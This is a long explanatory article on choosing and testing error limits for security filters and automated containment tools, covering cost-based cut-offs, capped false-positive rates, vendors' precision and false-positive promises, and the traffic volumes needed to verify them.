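Capacity is also a poor guide to harm when the people affected don't report the problem. An employee who cannot reach the payroll system will call the help desk, but a blocked shopper probably won't. The company should therefore estimate false blocks from a sample of blocked connections instead of counting complaints.

Where people review alerts before anyone acts on them, the organisation can rank the alerts and have staff work down the list until they run out of time. Henze (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets. The best combinations averaged 0.92 on a measure of the chance that a real attack ranks above a false alert, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity label. Ranking suits teams of any size, but it works less well for automatic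 blocking, because a filter must allow or block each connection before the rest of the day's traffic arrives.

A precision target sets a much stricter limit. At 99% precision, the level Microsoft states for its automatic containment actions, the 90 correct blocks a day allow only about 0.9 false ones, a false-positive rate of 9 in 100 million. A containment tool is more likely to reach this precision than a traffic filter, which may have only a single request to analyze.

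### The cost rule

Neither of these limits takes account of the damage a missed attack does. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out a rule that does. Let *p* be the probability that a particular connection is hostile, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking the connection costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, because the block is a mistake only if the connection is legitimate. Letting it through costs *p* × C_FN on average. Blocking is cheaper when

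(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false block costs the company $50 in staff time and lost work, and a missed attack costs $50,000. The cut-off for blocking is an attack probability of 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%. The company should then block even a connection that is 99.8% likely to be legitimate, because one missed attack costs as much as 1,000 false blocks.

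This is a score cut-off. The matching error limit is the share of the company's legitimate connections that the model would block at that cut-off.

The company has to measure both costs from the same baseline. If the $50 includes ten minutes for a technician to investigate a block, the company should also count those ten minutes when the block is correct. Elkan found this kind of mistake in a widely used set of loan data. Under its published costs, turning down a bad customer was better for the bank than turning down a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases.

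Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a genuine one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. A company could likewise set a lower cut-off for blocking connections to its payroll database than for blocking visits to its public brochure.

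The rule also needs *calibrated* scores, meaning that about one in a thousand connections rated at 0.1% is hostile. Many models rank connections well but produce overconfident scores. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost cut-off cannot guarantee error rates when probabilities are badly calibrated. Elkan's remedy for a model that ranks well is to try different cut-offs on past data and keep the one with the lowest cost.

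Counting the base rate twice is an easy mistake. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which a false alert costs one minute, a missed intrusion costs ten, and 1% of events are intrusions. The cost rule gives a cut-off of 1/11, or 9%. The paper instead gets 91%, because it multiplies each cost by how common that kind of event is. But it then compares this cut-off with a probability that already reflects how rare intrusions are. An event with a 50% chance of being an intrusion would raise no alert, although ignoring it costs five minutes on average and checking it costs half a minute. The paper's formula would be right for a model whose probabilities are calculated as if half of all events were attacks. In the running example, the same mistake would move the cut-off from 0.1% to 99%.

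### Why the rules disagree

So far the detection rate has stayed at 90%, but with any one model a stricter cut-off also lets more attacks through. Suppose the company tries three cut-offs on the same model, with these daily results:

| Cut-off | Attacks blocked | False blocks | Precision | Cost of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | $1.0 million |
| Middle | 60 | 200 | 23% | $2.0 million |
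| Strict | 30 | 0.3 | 99% | $3.5 million |

The loose setting is the cheapest, the middle one stays within the help desk's capacity, and the strict one meets the precision target. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 9,800 false blocks, which cost $490,000, but stops 30 more attacks, which would have cost $1.5 million. Precision doesn't count missed attacks, so the strict setting scores 99% while letting 70 attacks through. Precision is also an average over all blocks, whereas the cost rule sets the threshold at the least suspicious connection still worth blocking.

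That comparison assumes that the ten-thousandth false block costs the same $50 as the first. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent decisions from those that share a fixed quota, such as beds in an intensive care unit. The cost rule applies to independent decisions. A help desk that can reverse only 200 blocks a day has a quota, and 10,000 false blocks in one day would take it 50 days to clear, by which time many of the customers would have left.

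Suppose each false block beyond the first 200 costs $500 because the person has to wait. The loose setting now costs about $5.4 million a day, more than the $5 million it would cost to switch the filter off and let in all 100 attacks. The middle setting still costs $2.0 million, so it becomes the best of the three. Costs can also rise when the people checking the filter's decisions become less accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes alert fatigue as the point at which false positives, uninvestigated alerts or the decline in analysts' accuracy exceed what a site can tolerate.

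The other weak point is the assumed cost of $50,000 per missed attack. At ten misses a day, the company would lose $182 million a year, a loss that would be obvious in most companies' accounts. If its records show annual losses of $2 million from attacks that got past the filter, the average miss costs about $550 and the cut-off rises from 0.1% to about 8%. The average is far below the cost of a serious break-in because other defences stop most attacks that pass the filter.

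Erbacher would assign every attack a detector misses a cost of $3.92 million, his figure for the average successful attack. At that cost, the company's cut-off would be 0.0013%. Since the base rate is 0.001%, the filter would have to block any connection slightly more suspicious than average.

A company with few past incidents cannot estimate the average cost of a missed attack well, because one rare disaster may account for most of it. If 99 missed attacks in 100 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $4.9 million, the average is about $50,000, but a company that has seen only the smaller losses would estimate $1,000. Flores and colleagues recommend judging a model over a plausible range of cost ratios. If the loss per miss ranged from $5,000 to $500,000, the company's cut-off would range from 1% down to 0.01%.

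Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, go further in their economic model of language models in security teams. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, run the calculation many times with random draws, and report how often the investment loses money. But they leave out the work of containing and recovering from an attack, partly because it varies so much between sites and can take weeks. An operator choosing a cut-off must include this work because it is a large part of the cost of a missed attack.

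Some of the disagreement disappears if the filter can send connections to human review as well as block or allow them. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows that adding review at a fixed cost produces two cut-offs, with review in between. Suppose a review costs the company $5 and a missed attack really does cost $50,000. Allowing a connection is cheapest when the probability of an attack is below 0.01%, because the expected damage is then less than $5. Blocking without review is cheapest when the probability is above 90%, because the expected cost of a false block is then less than $5. The automatic blocks would then have high precision, and people would review the less certain cases.

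The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. But PixSim assumes that analysts refuse 85% of fraudulent alerts when someone has taken over an account and only 55% when a fraudster has talked the victim into paying. Reviewers also have limited time, and many connections could fall between 0.01% and 90%. For sign-ins, requesting a second factor can replace much of the analysts' review.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

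An organisation that cannot put a price on a missed attack can use the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps one kind of error and makes the other as small as possible. The company would cap its false-positive rate at 2 in 100,000 and choose the model and cut-off that catch the most attacks within that limit. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, point out that costs are unknown in most applications, and that assigning them can be immoral, for example where one of the errors is a missed diagnosis. The approach works equally well with a cap on missed attacks, but the company has far more legitimate connections than attacks on which to measure an error rate.

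A classifier can still exceed a cap on its error rate after its cut-off has been raised until the rate in a sample of past traffic just meets the cap. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports 1,000 simulations of this method with a cap of 5%. About half of the resulting classifiers exceeded the cap on the wider population, because a sample contains slightly too few hard-to-classify cases about as often as slightly too many.

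Their method leaves a safety margin. It holds back some legitimate events from training, scores them with the finished model and sorts the scores. It then picks the lowest cut-off at which the chance of exceeding the cap is small, say 5%. If the company holds back a million legitimate connections, its cap of 2 in 100,000 corresponds to 20 of them. To be 95% sure of staying within the cap, it should set the cut-off so that no more than 12 score above it. The method needs at least about 150,000 held-back connections to work with this cap, according to the formula in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018).

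Wrong labels can make the cut-off much too strict. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) discusses this problem and ways to correct for it. If the company took a million ordinary connections and assumed they were all legitimate, about 10 would be hostile at its base rate. The model would give high scores to about 9 of those, which would fill 9 of the 12 places above the cut-off. Only 3 legitimate connections in a million would then be above it, although the cap allows 20, and the filter would miss more attacks than necessary.

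A cap still implies a price for a missed attack, because every cut-off does. Suppose that with the cap of 2 in 100,000, connections just below the cut-off have a 5% chance of being hostile. Blocking 20 of them would, on average, stop one attack and cause 19 false blocks, at a cost of $950. A manager who refuses to block them is treating a missed attack as less serious than $950 of disruption. If the company believes its own figure of $50,000 for a missed attack, it should hire more help desk staff and raise the cap.

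### When attacks become ten times more common

Suppose hostile connections rise from 100 a day to 1,000 while total traffic and the filter's detection rate stay the same. The filter now blocks 900 attacks a day and misses 100.

| Rule | With 100 attacks a day | With 1,000 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's false-positive rate of 0.1% | 10,000 false blocks, precision 0.9% | 10,000 false blocks, precision 8.3% |
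| Help desk limit of 200 false blocks | Rate of 2 in 100,000, precision 31% | Rate of 2 in 100,000, precision 82% |
| Precision of 99% | About 1 false block, 9 in 100 million | About 9 false blocks, 9 in 10 million |
| Cost rule ($50 and $50,000) | Block above 0.1% | Block above 0.1%, using updated probabilities |

The help desk's limit stays the same because it depends on the number of legitimate connections and the staff available. The precision target allows ten times as many false blocks because the system is also blocking more attacks. A supplier that commits only to a precision target could therefore meet it during a wave of attacks while locking out far more legitimate users than before.

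The cost rule's cut-off also stays at 0.1%, but more connections now exceed it. A connection that had a 0.01% chance of being hostile before the wave now has about a 0.1% chance on the same evidence. Elkan gives a formula for updating a model's probabilities to reflect this change. If nobody updates them, the company can get the same result by lowering the cut-off on the old probabilities to 0.01%. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that this works because the best decisions depend only on the frequency of each class multiplied by the cost of misclassifying it. Ten times as many attacks therefore have the same effect as missed attacks that cost $500,000 each. Either way, the filter should block more connections, so the cost rule conflicts more with the help desk's limit just when the staff are likely to be busiest.

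Before loosening the filter, the company should check what the extra attacks are. A sudden rise often consists of one kind of attack, which the model may catch more or less often than the usual mixture. If the extra 900 connections all come from one intruder guessing passwords, missing several of them may lead to only one break-in. If the total possible damage is no greater than before, the average cost per missed connection falls from $50,000 to $5,000. This cancels the tenfold rise in frequency, so the company should keep blocking the same connections.

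## Choosing which error measure to commit to

When attacks became ten times more common, the help desk's limit on false blocks stayed the same, but the supplier could lock out many more legitimate users under a precision target. Anyone who promises a limit, in a contract or an internal policy, is therefore choosing which number stays fixed when conditions change. Microsoft has chosen precision for its containment tool, while Cisco and the makers of a detector called Gate have chosen the false-positive rate.

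### Microsoft's 99% precision

Microsoft bases its 99% figure for containment actions on live use instead of a test set. New detectors first run in *shadow mode*, which Microsoft calls audit mode, where they record what they would have done without acting. Microsoft then gradually releases those that meet its quality requirements, and its staff continue to review the detectors' actions. Customers can exempt particular users, devices or network addresses, though Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the protection.

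In May 2026 Microsoft released a preview of automatic device isolation. Restricting a user's account does not stop malicious code already running on the user's laptop, but isolating the laptop cuts that code off from the attacker. Isolation works only on workstations and ends automatically after a set time, and customers can choose some services to keep connected. According to Microsoft, the tool isolates a device only at a confidence threshold that the company maintains at 99% precision.

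Microsoft's example comes from QNET, a direct-selling company where a user had opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20, the tool selected isolation 102 seconds later, and the laptop was offline by 09:25:28. Few security teams could investigate an alert in 128 seconds, which is the main argument for letting software act alone. But Microsoft chose this example, and one success doesn't show how often the tool isolates a healthy laptop.

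The precision for a single customer may also be far from 99%, because it depends on how often attackers target that customer. Suppose the tool wrongly contains one laptop a year at each of two companies, and correctly contains 99 at the first and one at the second. Its precision is 99% at the first company and 50% at the second, even though it wrongly contains the same number of laptops at both. An average over all actions would mostly reflect the heavily attacked company. Precision also leaves out missed attacks.

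Microsoft itself classifies the outcomes, using machine-learning outputs, signals from its other products and the judgement of its experts. Some of this evidence probably overlaps with the evidence that triggered the action, so a faulty signal could make a wrong action look correct. Early containment also makes checking harder, because nobody can observe what the suspected attacker would have done next. Customers may have better information, such as knowing that a suspected attack was actually a new backup program, so they should keep their own record of which actions were wrong.

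The customer and Microsoft might disagree about what counts as an error. Microsoft says its predictive shielding feature restricts powerful accounts whose passwords an attacker probably had the chance to steal, before anyone misuses the accounts. Suppose five administrators have signed in to a machine, an intruder steals one of their passwords, and the tool restricts all five accounts. Precision is 100% if exposure is enough to justify a restriction, but 20% if the password must have been stolen.

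### Cisco's fixed false-positive rate

Cisco's method is for security models that engineers retrain often, such as detectors of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A retrained model may score the same request quite differently. Suppose a customer blocks every request that scores above 0.82, and one legitimate request in 1,000 scores that high. After an update, one in 200 might, so the customer would have five times as many false blocks without having changed a setting.

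*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes how Cisco prevents this. Before each release, engineers run the new model on a large sample of legitimate events and sort the scores. They might find that only one legitimate request in 1,000 scores above 0.91. A small conversion program shipped with the model then turns 0.91 into a *calibrated score* of 0.50. The next release will have a different conversion, but one legitimate request in 1,000 will still score above 0.50, so a customer who blocks at 0.50 can keep that setting.

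The scale has the same fixed points for every model:

| Calibrated score | Share of legitimate events at or above it | Cisco's example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | Add detail to the logs |
| 0.30 | 1% | Alert |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | Block |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | |
| 0.85 | 0.001% | |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% | |

Between these points, each equal increase in the score divides the false-positive rate by the same factor. A score of 0.40 is halfway between the scores for 1% (10⁻²) and 0.1% (10⁻³), so it corresponds to a rate of 10⁻²·⁵, or about 0.32%.

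Berlin chose the false-positive rate because legitimate traffic changes more slowly than attacks and there is far more of it to measure. Engineers can estimate the rate without knowing what next month's attacks will look like, which they cannot do for precision.

With the false-positive rate fixed, a better model catches more attacks within what Cisco calls the customer's "false-positive budget." A worse model could also stay within that budget. Berlin points out that the scale would remain accurate for a model that had stopped catching attacks, so engineers have to compare the detection rates of candidate models separately.

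Berlin tested the conversion on public records of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Berlin fitted it on 59,706 genuine payments and checked it on 139,315 others. The setting meant to flag 1% of genuine payments flagged 1.02%, and the setting for 0.1% flagged 0.1005% while catching 83% of the fraud. The setting for 0.01% flagged 13 payments, or 0.0093%, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. The original scores would have been a poor guide for a customer because the 0.1% setting corresponded to a score of 0.02 and the 0.01% setting to 0.9993.

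These are good results for a fairly easy test. Both groups of payments came from the same collection, so legitimate behaviour had no chance to change between them. Berlin also used only one model, so the experiment did not include the retraining that the method is meant to handle. The result for 0.01% is also doubtful because, as Berlin mentions, 24 genuine payments in the fitting sample tied for the highest score, so the model must flag either none of the sample or at least 0.04% of it.

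Berlin considers an error rate of one in 1,000 a practical starting point for automatic action in AI security. That rate would be far too high for the example company, which has 10 million connections a day and a help desk that can reverse only 200 false blocks. The company would have to block at a calibrated score of about 0.8.

### Gate's 1% ceiling

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, set a looser limit for Gate, which also detects attacks on language models. They tested it on 12,111 samples from 16 public collections. They picked the cut-off with the best F1 score, a kind of average of precision and detection rate, among those that kept the false-positive rate at or below 1%. They used this cut-off for every collection. Many published evaluations instead tune a separate one for each, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use.

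Goehausen and Sousa say that when the false positive rate exceeds roughly 1%, operators report alert fatigue and users start to ignore or bypass the detector. They call the 1% threshold a deployment choice and cite no study for it. Fatigue probably depends more on how many false alerts people see and how often an alert turns out to be real than on the false positive rate itself. At a 1% rate, a service with 500 legitimate prompts a day produces five false alerts daily, while one with a million produces 10,000.

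The ceiling also made Gate miss more attacks. With the ceiling at 1%, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks. The cut-off with the best F1 score overall caught 98.9%, but wrongly flagged 4.2% of legitimate prompts. For an operator that receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, the ceiling would prevent about 32,000 false flags and let through 35 more attacks. It would be worth having only if a missed attack did less harm than about 900 false flags.

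Lakera, another company, advertises a false-positive rate as low as 0.1–0.2% for its competing product. Goehausen and Sousa report that this figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark and that the product was tuned for each customer. On NotInject, a public set of harmless prompts that tests for excessive blocking, independent researchers found that Lakera's product flagged 12.4%. Gate flagged 2.7%, well above its overall rate of 1%. Lakera may have improved its product since that test, and a well-tuned product could do much better on one customer's traffic than on a deliberately difficult test. A buyer should still ask what traffic an advertised rate refers to. Goehausen and Sousa found that published results for competing products included the false-positive rate less often than any other measure.

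### When a false-positive rate is the right promise

A false-positive rate suits a filter that judges every event, because the operator can count legitimate events and estimate how many the filter will block. This estimate holds only while those events resemble the sample used to set the cut-off. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested several detectors of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to make a language model break its rules. It set each cut-off to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. On real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5%, and one detector wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

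The unit used to measure a false-alarm rate matters as much as the percentage. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that probe a network together, with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of complete traffic streams. At that rate, a hundred of the largest streams in its tests, each containing 30,000 requests, would produce about one false alarm in 3 million requests. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of individual requests would raise 30,000 false alarms on the same traffic. The researchers caution that their 1% is not a universal rate for live networks.

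A low average error rate can also hide serious disruption for a small group. Suppose a filter blocks 0.1% of a company's legitimate connections. If all the blocked connections come from a branch office that makes 1% of the legitimate total, that office loses one in ten of its legitimate connections. *ConformalGuard* (2026) presents a method that limits how many legitimate emails trigger each level of response, as long as new emails resemble earlier ones. The method does not guarantee equal treatment of different groups or any particular detection rate. An operator that wants to protect the branch office needs to set a separate limit on how many of that office's legitimate connections are blocked.

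### When precision is the right promise

Precision is more useful than the false-positive rate to an analyst who has to decide whether an isolated laptop is really under attack. It also suits containment tools because their false-positive rate is hard to define. These tools combine thousands of signals into a few incidents, and it is unclear whether the legitimate events to count are signals, laptops or days of normal use.

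A vendor's precision figure may come from a test set with a much higher share of attacks than real traffic. Gate's precision was 99.6% at its 1% ceiling, but nearly three-quarters of the test samples were attacks. Cisco says attacks usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic. At 0.1%, Gate's precision would be about 9%.

A small customer would also struggle to check a promised precision. Suppose a tool contains 20 devices in a year and all of them turn out to be under attack. A tool with a true precision of 86% would produce the same result about one year in 20.

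Buyers can mistake other error measures for precision, the share of automatic decisions that are correct. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) studies software that labels alerts with the attacker's technique and leaves uncertain cases to people. The paper's guarantee limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all attack alerts. If the software receives 1,000 attack alerts, labels 20 of them itself and gets 10 wrong, the error rate covered by the guarantee is 1%, but half of the automatic decisions are wrong. The paper reports both kinds of error rate but guarantees only the first.

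### Why expected cost works better inside the organisation

Expected cost is the best basis for choosing a cut-off because it weighs missed attacks against false blocks. It can also account for how wrong the detector's score was for each attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures how confidently a prompt-injection detector classified the attacks it missed as harmless. If people review borderline cases, they may catch an attack that scored just below the cut-off, but they will never see one that scored close to zero. Two detectors with the same detection rate can therefore cause a company different losses.

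Total cost makes a poor promise to customers or staff, though. If a false block costs $50 and a missed attack costs $50,000, a supplier could catch ten more attacks a day, block 10,000 more legitimate connections, and report the same total cost. The company would gain from the attacks caught, while customers and staff would bear much of the extra disruption. Both costs are also estimates, and a manager could revise them after a quiet year to justify blocking less.

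A company can avoid much of this by using expected cost to choose the cut-off and then recording the resulting error rates. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* recommends reporting error counts with a named dataset, a definition of each class and the cut-off in use. The example company might specify that its filter will block at most 2 in 100,000 legitimate connections in any month and at least 60% of the attacks in an agreed test set. Without the second requirement, a filter that blocked nothing would comply. The company should also name who decides whether a blocked connection was legitimate. For a containment tool, a count such as "no more than two healthy laptops isolated per year" is easier to check than a percentage.

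### When correct detections cause the disruption

All these limits assume that harm comes from wrong decisions. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a paper published by the security training organisation SANS Institute, Enriquez (2026) argues that an attacker can make a containment tool shut down the organisation it protects. The attacker deliberately behaves suspiciously enough to reach the tool's confidence threshold, and the tool then disables the accounts that staff need.

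CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an experiment in which Enriquez built a test network with 18 users and imitated an intruder working through several of their accounts. Microsoft's tool disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, which made the domain (the shared system through which staff sign in) inaccessible. Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025, in which one employee entered a password on a fake website. The tool disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts mistook these restrictions for the attack spreading and called in security leadership.

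The tool was right about the employee's stolen password and may well have been right about the test accounts, since an intruder appeared to be using them, so its precision could have been perfect in both cases. Enriquez criticises threshold-based tools for not consistently accounting for how their actions will affect the whole organisation. An experiment with 18 accounts cannot establish how a large company's network would respond, and an intruder who can act as many different users already has dangerous access. Still, the tool's actions might help an attacker who only wants to stop a company from working.

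Microsoft declined to comment on the paper when CSO Online asked. It advised customers to adjust the tool for particular devices and users but keep it on, because even a few extra minutes can let an attacker do serious damage. Its documentation describes several safeguards that partly address the criticism. For critical machines, the tool blocks specific kinds of traffic, which Microsoft says stops an attack from spreading without reducing productivity. Isolation also expires, and staff can end it earlier.

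Customers have to configure some of the protection themselves, and the setting names can be misleading. According to Microsoft, a device group set to "Semi" automation can still trigger containment without anyone's approval. Only "no automated response" exempts the group, and Microsoft recommends that setting for just a few devices. Exempting only an emergency account, as Microsoft advises for sign-in policies, would be safer than exempting every administrator's account, because those are the accounts an intruder most wants.

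Enriquez calls for safeguards that factor in an account's privileges and for system-wide limits. For example, a company could let the tool disable five accounts, correctly or not, before a person has to approve any more. With that limit, 13 of the 18 accounts in the experiment would have kept working. In a real ransomware attack, the intruder could keep using those 13 until someone responded, so a company with nobody on duty at night would need a higher limit than one whose analysts answer within minutes.

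## Testing whether a system meets its limit before release

Once the example company has chosen a limit, it has to find out whether the filter it plans to buy stays within that limit. It can replay recorded traffic through the filter, or run the filter in shadow mode, and count the mistakes. A stricter limit requires more traffic to test. Missed attacks are much harder to measure than false blocks, because nobody can collect a representative sample of future attacks.

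### How many connections to test

Suppose the filter wrongly blocks a share *p* of legitimate connections and the company tests *n* of them. If each connection is a separate chance to go wrong, the probability of an error-free test is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would give an error-free test less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

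(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so after *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

The strictest limit in the running example, 9 false blocks in 100 million, came from the target of 99% precision. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a test of this limit needs about 33 million legitimate connections without an error, or 3.3 days of the company's traffic. Testing the help desk's limit of 2 in 100,000 takes only 150,000 connections, or about 22 minutes of traffic.

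Many good filters would fail a test that allows no errors. A filter whose true error rate is half the strict limit would make 1.5 errors on average in 33 million connections, and would pass only 22% of the time. The company can allow a few errors if it tests more traffic. After one error, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the test needs 53 million connections. After ten errors, it is about 17/*n*, so the test needs 188 million connections, which takes 19 days. The filter at half the limit would pass this longer test about 75% of the time.

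Berlin derives a companion rule for estimating the rate itself. In a sample of *n* legitimate connections, the measured rate usually falls within 2√(*p*/*n*) of the true one. To keep that margin below a fraction *r* of the rate, set 2√(*p*/*n*) equal to *r* × *p*, which gives

*n* = 4 / (*r*² × *p*)

For an estimate within 50%, *r* is 0.5 and *n* is 16/*p*. A sample of that size should contain about 16 errors. That count typically varies by the square root of 16, which is 4, and twice that is 8, or half of 16.

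| Limit on false blocks | Legitimate connections needed if the filter makes no errors | Connections needed to estimate the rate within 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 160,000 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 150,000 | 800,000 |
| 9 in 100 million | 33 million | 178 million |

More precise estimates need much larger tests. At a limit of 0.1%, Berlin's rule requires 64,000 legitimate events for an estimate within 25% and 400,000 for one within 10%.

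Both rules apply only if the company finalized the model and the cut-off before the test. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a filter, each with an error rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of an error-free result, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. A company that adjusts the filter after a failed test should therefore test the new version on fresh traffic.

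Staff also have to decide which blocks were false positives. This is manageable because they need to examine only the connections that the filter blocked, or about 300 in the 3.3-day test if it stops 90 attacks a day. But the strict limit allows no errors in that test, so a single misjudged block can change the result.

### Why similar connections count for less

The rule of three applies only if each connection adds a separate piece of evidence, which is rarely true of network traffic. A backup program may open 100 nearly identical connections each time it runs, and the filter will probably treat them all alike. If all the company's traffic came in such groups, 33 million connections would contain only 330,000 separate cases. An error-free test would then support a limit of about 9 in a million, 100 times looser than the company wanted. To support the original limit, the company would need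 to test 3.3 billion connections, or 11 months of traffic.

Real traffic probably lies somewhere between these extremes. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* points out that a table of total errors doesn't show how many independent observations it contains. The company has to work that out from the records, which it can do by grouping connections by program, user and day, then counting the groups that contain an error. If 40 false blocks come from one program on one afternoon, they are closer to one independent error than to 40, although the help desk still has to reverse all 40.

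A short test can also miss whole kinds of legitimate activity. A test that runs from Tuesday to Friday contains no weekend backups and may contain no month-end payroll run. Testing more connections from those four days would not fill the gaps. The company would learn more from a smaller sample spread over several weeks.

Near-copies cause a different problem when engineers split one dataset into training and test sets. If one copy lands in each set, the model has in effect seen the test question in advance. To measure this effect, Goehausen and Sousa evaluated the Gate detector twice, once with the prompts split at random and once with near-duplicates kept in the same set. A higher score on the random split suggests that copies inflated the result.

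### What a sample of attacks can support

The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. If a filter catches 29 attacks out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10%, because a filter that missed 10% would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), which covers factory inspection, gives the exact formula and the same figures of 29 error-free cases for a limit of 10% and 299 for 1%. It adds that the cases must be representative and effectively independent.

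A representative sample of attacks is hard to get. Suppose 20 of the 29 attacks in the test were guessed passwords and nine were floods of traffic. The test supports a miss rate under 10% for that mix of attacks. If half of next month's attacks use stolen session cookies, which the filter never catches, it will miss at least half of all attacks that month.

Test datasets also contain fewer independent attacks than records. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) counts the separate attacks in several public datasets. CIC-IDS2017, one of the most popular, has 251,723 records of denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a server, but those records come from only five attacks. Catching all five would support only the claim that a model's miss rate is under 45%.

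*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measured how much the choice of attacks matters. Zaro trained two models that combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost) and two small neural networks on a corrected version of the same dataset, and set each model's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of legitimate connections. Zaro then tested each model in three ways. The first test used the same kinds of attack as the training data, and the second used those attacks altered to make them harder to recognise. For the third, Zaro removed one family of attacks from the training data, such as password guessing or port scans (searches for open services), retrained the model and tested it on the missing family.

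| Model | Known attacks caught | Altered known attacks caught, worst result | Unseen families caught, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Zaro originally planned to use the altered attacks as a substitute for new ones and added the missing families only as a check, which showed that the substitute was inadequate. The random forest caught nearly twice as many of the unseen attacks as XGBoost, but a buyer who saw only the first two columns would have no reason to prefer it.

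The averages also hide large differences between attack families and between runs. Every model caught a family of distributed floods that was missing from its training data, probably because other floods remained. XGBoost caught only 4% of unseen password guessing. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four, although the runs differed only in which records Zaro drew and how the model started its training. Some families had very few records, so their individual figures are rough. The gap between known and unseen attacks appeared again on a second dataset, though it was smaller for the tree models.

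These results come from two related collections of test traffic, and a larger model with more varied training data might do better. Still, they are a good reason to ask a supplier which kinds of attack it held out of training. Holding out one kind takes only a few extra training runs.

### Attackers who adapt

Even a perfectly representative sample of last year's attacks would not show what future attacks will look like. Cisco describes the attacks in a training set as a record of the past, not a stable sample of future ones. Attacks change mainly because attackers respond to the filter. Suppose a filter catches 95 out of 100 test attacks, and the five it misses all guess passwords very slowly, at one attempt an hour. The test correctly measures a 5% miss rate, but once attackers discover that slow guessing works, they will all use it, and the miss rate will approach 100% even though the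 filter hasn't changed.

A confidence bound on missed attacks means less than the same bound on false blocks, because it applies only to the mix of attacks it was measured on, and attackers can change that mix whenever they like. Three kinds of test give the company more useful information, though each has gaps.

In a *red-team exercise*, people attack the system as a determined intruder would. If they get past the filter, they have proved that it can be bypassed, and the company can usually fix the weakness. Failure shows only that this team could not find a way through with the time, skill and information it had, so the report should record all three, along with everything the team tried. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who targets the particular system, and giving the testers full knowledge of the model where possible.

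Random changes to attacks are a poor substitute for a person trying to evade detection. When Zaro changed attacks at random by an amount a real attacker could plausibly manage, the 1D-CNN caught 99.9% of them. Detection fell to 90.9% when a program made changes of the same size but repeatedly checked the model's score and kept those that lowered it. With much larger changes, detection was 96.7% for the random method and 18.7% for the search. Zaro considers the larger changes a stress test because they multiply a typical measurement, such as a packet count, by about five.

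For the tree models, Zaro could also calculate whether any permitted change would evade detection. For at least 99.8% of the attacks tested, no change of the plausible size would hide the attack. This is stronger evidence than a team's failure to find an evasion. However, the result applies only to changes in measurements that Zaro assumed an attacker could control, and it does not cover new families of attack.

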